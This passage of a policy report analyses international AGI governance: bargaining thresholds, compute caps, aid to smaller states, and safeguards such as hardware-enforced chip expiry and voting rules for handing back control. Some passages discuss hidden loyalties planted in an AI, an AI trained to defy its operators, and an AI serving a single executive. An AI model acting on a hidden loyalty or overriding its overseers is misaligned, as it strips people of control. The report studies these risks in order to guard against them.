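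| 70% | 40% | 9% |
| 80% | 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 60% | 33% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that each side would trust the other to honour the division, which makes a deal look easier to reach than it is. It also treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If both governments thought a catastrophe was worse than losing by as much as losing is worse than winning, the 23% in the table would fall to 9%.

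The calculation suggests two ways to bring the governments closer to agreement. Better information about each other's progress could reduce their combined optimism, and evidence of danger could raise their estimates of c. The dialogue might help with both, though only slightly while Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good".

### A share for everyone else

Countries without frontier AI would give up little under a compute cap, but they bear some of the risks and have almost no say. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that small states often cannot contribute to the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed a switch to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants the switch to be a condition of purchase.

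These countries are also badly prepared for incidents. According to Mediafax, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said high-income countries have about 500 response teams and low-income countries have six. A treaty that only restricted training would not change this, so these countries have good reason to ask for money, computing power and expertise in return for their support.

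The sums offered so far are small. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors. Divided equally among 180 countries, $3 billion would come to about $17 million each, a small fraction of what MacAskill's plan might pay them every year if his project became hugely profitable.

Giving other countries a share would leave less for the United States and China to divide. If the two powers had to give up 10% of the prize, the smallest risk at which a deal is possible would rise from 23% to 31% in the table's third row. They might therefore prefer a deal that excludes everyone else. That would be unsafe if the excluded countries had enough chips for a large training run or were essential to the supply chain.

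China has already begun to compete for these countries' support. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A country that can choose between Chinese and American partners can ask for better terms, but each power may use such partnerships to build its own bloc instead of a common regime.

American policy on data centres is a further obstacle. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build them outside the United States. If he keeps to that policy, those companies could not build the overseas sites that both MacAskill's project and Plan A call for.

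## What would stop a temporary custodian from staying?

A government willing to join an interim regime would still have to trust the custodian to leave. The custodian's staff might never give up control, or one member might take over the custodian. Both dangers grow with the custodian's power, so they are greatest for a joint project that builds AGI.

### From AGI project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how such a project could end up ruling the world without anyone having planned it:

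1. Somebody has to decide which values and instructions the AI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AI and its successors.
2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence.
3. The project uses it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
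4. The project could then return power, for example by publishing its models, but that "would be the project's choice".

The argument assumes that alignment works and that progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. Forethought calls the scenario speculative. If rivals soon caught up, the project would be powerful but would not rule anyone.

Forethought concludes that this possibility strengthens the case for putting several democratic governments in charge, under explicitly interim arrangements. It favours interim arrangements because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and people would do better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill applies the idea to all major new institutions of this kind, which would need fresh authorisation after some period.

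Sharing the project among governments makes outside pressure less effective. Other countries might force a single government to share AGI by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. If those countries were already members, few outsiders could make such threats, so the restraints would have to come from inside the project.

### Can a deadline bind a stronger body?

A deadline works as long as someone can impose serious consequences for ignoring it. Intelsat's members could impose them, but the members of a project with superintelligence might not be able to. Friedman says of Plan A that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting an agreement as relative power changes. In their Forethought paper on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was hugely powerful,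 and say they had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

MacAskill's draft treaty makes it harder to stop a temporary custodian from staying, because it lets members wait until five years after AGI to agree on permanent arrangements. If there were an intelligence explosion, members would have the least power over the project when that deadline arrived. They would have more leverage if they negotiated before AGI, but they would know less about what they were governing. They could decide before AGI which powers lapse if the talks fail, and leave the detailed constitution until later.

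The AI systems might also help enforce the deadline. The draft treaty in MacAskill's Forethought proposal calls for constraints that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Members could go further and train it to stop obeying the board when the board's mandate ends. This would work only if alignment worked and nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson think a hidden loyalty would probably be easier to install in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

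Training the AI to enforce the treaty against its own operators would also hand it some control. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, an online copy of Forethought's note, goes further and argues that an AI that rejects anything that would overthrow human rule has already taken over.

A custodian's promise to leave is more credible if it never builds superintelligence. Under the halt MIRI proposes, inspectors could stop training runs, but they would have no superintelligence of their own, and member governments would still have their armies. The inspectorate might outlast its purpose, but it could hardly defy the United States and China together.

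### Inertia, seizure and biased judges

An interim body can stay because its staff want to keep their jobs and its leaders want to keep their influence. If the rules continue by default, they can stay on without defying anyone. They can keep finding that the conditions for transfer are not quite met, or point to a new danger that they say only they can manage. Some companies might support them, since a company with permission to train would benefit from a regime that kept its competitors out. Ansari warns that centralised control over compute could let established AI companies capture the regulator, and could suppress academic and open-source research.

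Seizure by a host state is a different problem, because the custodian's staff may be the victims. The host government controls the police, the power supply and the border, so it might not need to send troops. Ansari notes that remote shutdown and location locks give control to the few states that produce chips, a group the United States currently dominates. Equipment meant to restrain a custodian could therefore help one country take its place.

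The people who judge readiness may have an interest in the answer. A contractor paid to build AGI benefits if its system is judged safe. Inspectors who would lose their jobs after a transfer have a reason to find problems. Governments may favor or oppose a transfer depending on whether they expect to win a renewed race. Biased judges can therefore cause a transfer to happen too early or prevent it altogether.

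### What each safeguard would do

Spreading data centres across several countries mainly guards against seizure by a host government. MacAskill would still put half of the project's computing power in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and capacity is easier to expand. If the American government seized that half, a training run that would have taken the whole project two months would take the government four. Spreading the data centres out would only delay the government unless the seized chips stopped working or the model weights stayed locked. It would also raise costs and give thieves more sites to attack.

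Letting several parties stop training guards against both a seizure and a reckless custodian, but the protection depends heavily on how many of them must agree to stop it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips that need a signed licence from any one of several major states. Nobody could cut off a user unless all those states agreed, which protects users from abuse. But if the host state were one of them, it could license the chips it had seized. If every state had to sign, any one of them could stop a seized data centre, but it could also stop a harmless one.

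A project can guard against biased judges by separating the people who run it from those who judge it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American government project might do this. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not assess their own work. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who would keep their names secret.

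An international project could copy this structure and let its members appoint the board. Decisions would take longer, and more people would have access to secrets. The board would also depend on the project's staff for information. And a board that drew its authority from Congress would do little to protect other countries from the American government.

An automatic expiry date would guard against a custodian staying on simply because no one acted to remove it. A body strong enough to ignore its members could also ignore a legal expiry date, but Aarne and Petrie propose building the expiry into the hardware. A security processor would enforce a set of agreed rules on each AI chip for a limited time, such as three months. The chip would then lock unless the approving states had signed new rules or an extension. A custodian that overstayed would lose its computing power unless it could bypass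 the processors or obtain chips without them.

If every approving state had to sign each extension, however, a state that had secretly freed its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring unanimous approval to change the rules, but only a majority to extend the existing ones. This would prevent a single state from blocking an extension, but it would bring back the problem of inertia, since a custodian with a friendly majority could stay indefinitely.

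Chips with expired rules could instead fall back to a basic level of service that allows small jobs, and perhaps models already judged safe, but not frontier training. Members could then let a mandate expire without shutting down much of the economy. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be very difficult to build into early versions. They also consider a ratchet that would only let rules become more permissive. It would stop a custodian from giving itself new powers, but members could not tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger.

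An outside court could rule that the mandate had ended or that a judge had a conflict of interest. Such a ruling would help against inertia and bias by giving staff and governments a clear reason to stop cooperating with the custodian. It would do less against a host state with troops in the data centre, and it might come too late.

An outside assembly could do the same job with more popular legitimacy, but members would have to agree on how to allocate its votes. Forethought calculates that one vote per country would give about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person could reward whichever country's population grew fastest, and advanced AI might let countries create large numbers of digital citizens. Forethought prefers giving each country a fixed share of the votes, although it accepts that these shares could become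 very disproportionate over time.

### Five, six or nine votes

Requiring more members to agree makes it harder for a faction to seize power, but also makes an honest transfer harder. A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a simple model of the first effect. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. With one leader in charge, the risk is 20%. If four leaders all have to collude, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

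That formula works when every leader in the group has to take part. In a nine-member project that requires six votes, any six members could collude, and there are 84 possible groups of six. The table allows for this, gives each member one vote, and assumes, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of approving a sound transfer. A bad transfer gives control to a successor that the colluding members intend to run as an autocracy.

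| Votes needed | Members needed to block | Chance that a sound transfer passes | Chance that a bad transfer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 13% | 0.00005% |

Raising the requirement from five votes to six makes a bad transfer less than a sixth as likely and lowers the chance of a sound one by only seven percentage points. Requiring all nine votes makes a bad transfer almost impossible, but it would also block most sound ones. If the interim terms continued after a failed vote, a custodian that wanted to stay would need only one friendly government to block a transfer under the nine-vote rule, compared with four under the six-vote rule.

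The same choice arises with the split model weights. Requiring all nine shares would give the strongest protection against a host state, but if one founder lost its share, nobody could recover the model.

The model's estimates also depend on leaders deciding independently, which allies in a crisis would not do. Suppose there is a 2% chance that American pressure or a shared panic makes all nine support a bad transfer. The risk of a bad transfer is then about 2.3% if six leaders must agree and 2.0% if all nine must. Requiring unanimity would barely make the project safer, and a sound transfer would still have only a 13% chance of approval.

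Giving one powerful member a veto, as MacAskill's plan in effect does for the United States, is a poor trade-off for similar reasons. Suppose a transfer needs the votes of six of nine members. Requiring the United States to be one of the six would cut the chance that a sound transfer passes from 91% to 75%, but would cut the chance that a bad one passes only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The United States may refuse to join without a veto, but in this model the veto adds little protection against bad transfers.

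A rule close to six therefore looks sensible, though the exact number depends on invented probabilities. Members could also give the custodian's staff less reason to welcome deadlock. If a vote on transfer failed, the custodian might keep its inspectors but lose the right to train more capable models. However, the project could then fall behind a secret rival while members argued.

### The danger of leaving too early

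Some writers worry more about what would happen without a custodian. Scher and colleagues expect that, under current conditions, a private company would probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps 1 to 10 people in control. They accept that enforcing the halt they propose could expand governments' domestic powers, but think safeguards could prevent misuse.

Forethought describes how a company could produce a dictator. The AI might obey the chief executive, or the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the company's normal governance survived, its largest shareholders would hold unelected political power. Forethought considers a company less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's own government could take control of it. But that would create a national project, set up in haste and without other countries.

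Belfield concedes that his joint project would concentrate power, but argues for comparing it with a single corporate or national project. That comparison is fair if only one project is likely to survive. If several could, Hadshar and Davidson's alternative of regulated competition deserves as much attention. They argue that the checks on a single project would depend on policy, making them easier to reverse than the limits competitors place on each other. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. Plan A tries to combine the two approaches by slowing development while "spreading power across more companies and countries", as Axios puts it.

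An early exit could disperse power or concentrate it, depending on who could use the chips afterwards. Members could make this a readiness criterion, for example by refusing any transfer that would leave one country with more than half of the world's frontier compute. The United States already has more than that, so returning control to states and companies today would not meet the criterion. The rule would guard against dominance by one country, but it would also give the custodian a defensible reason to stay.
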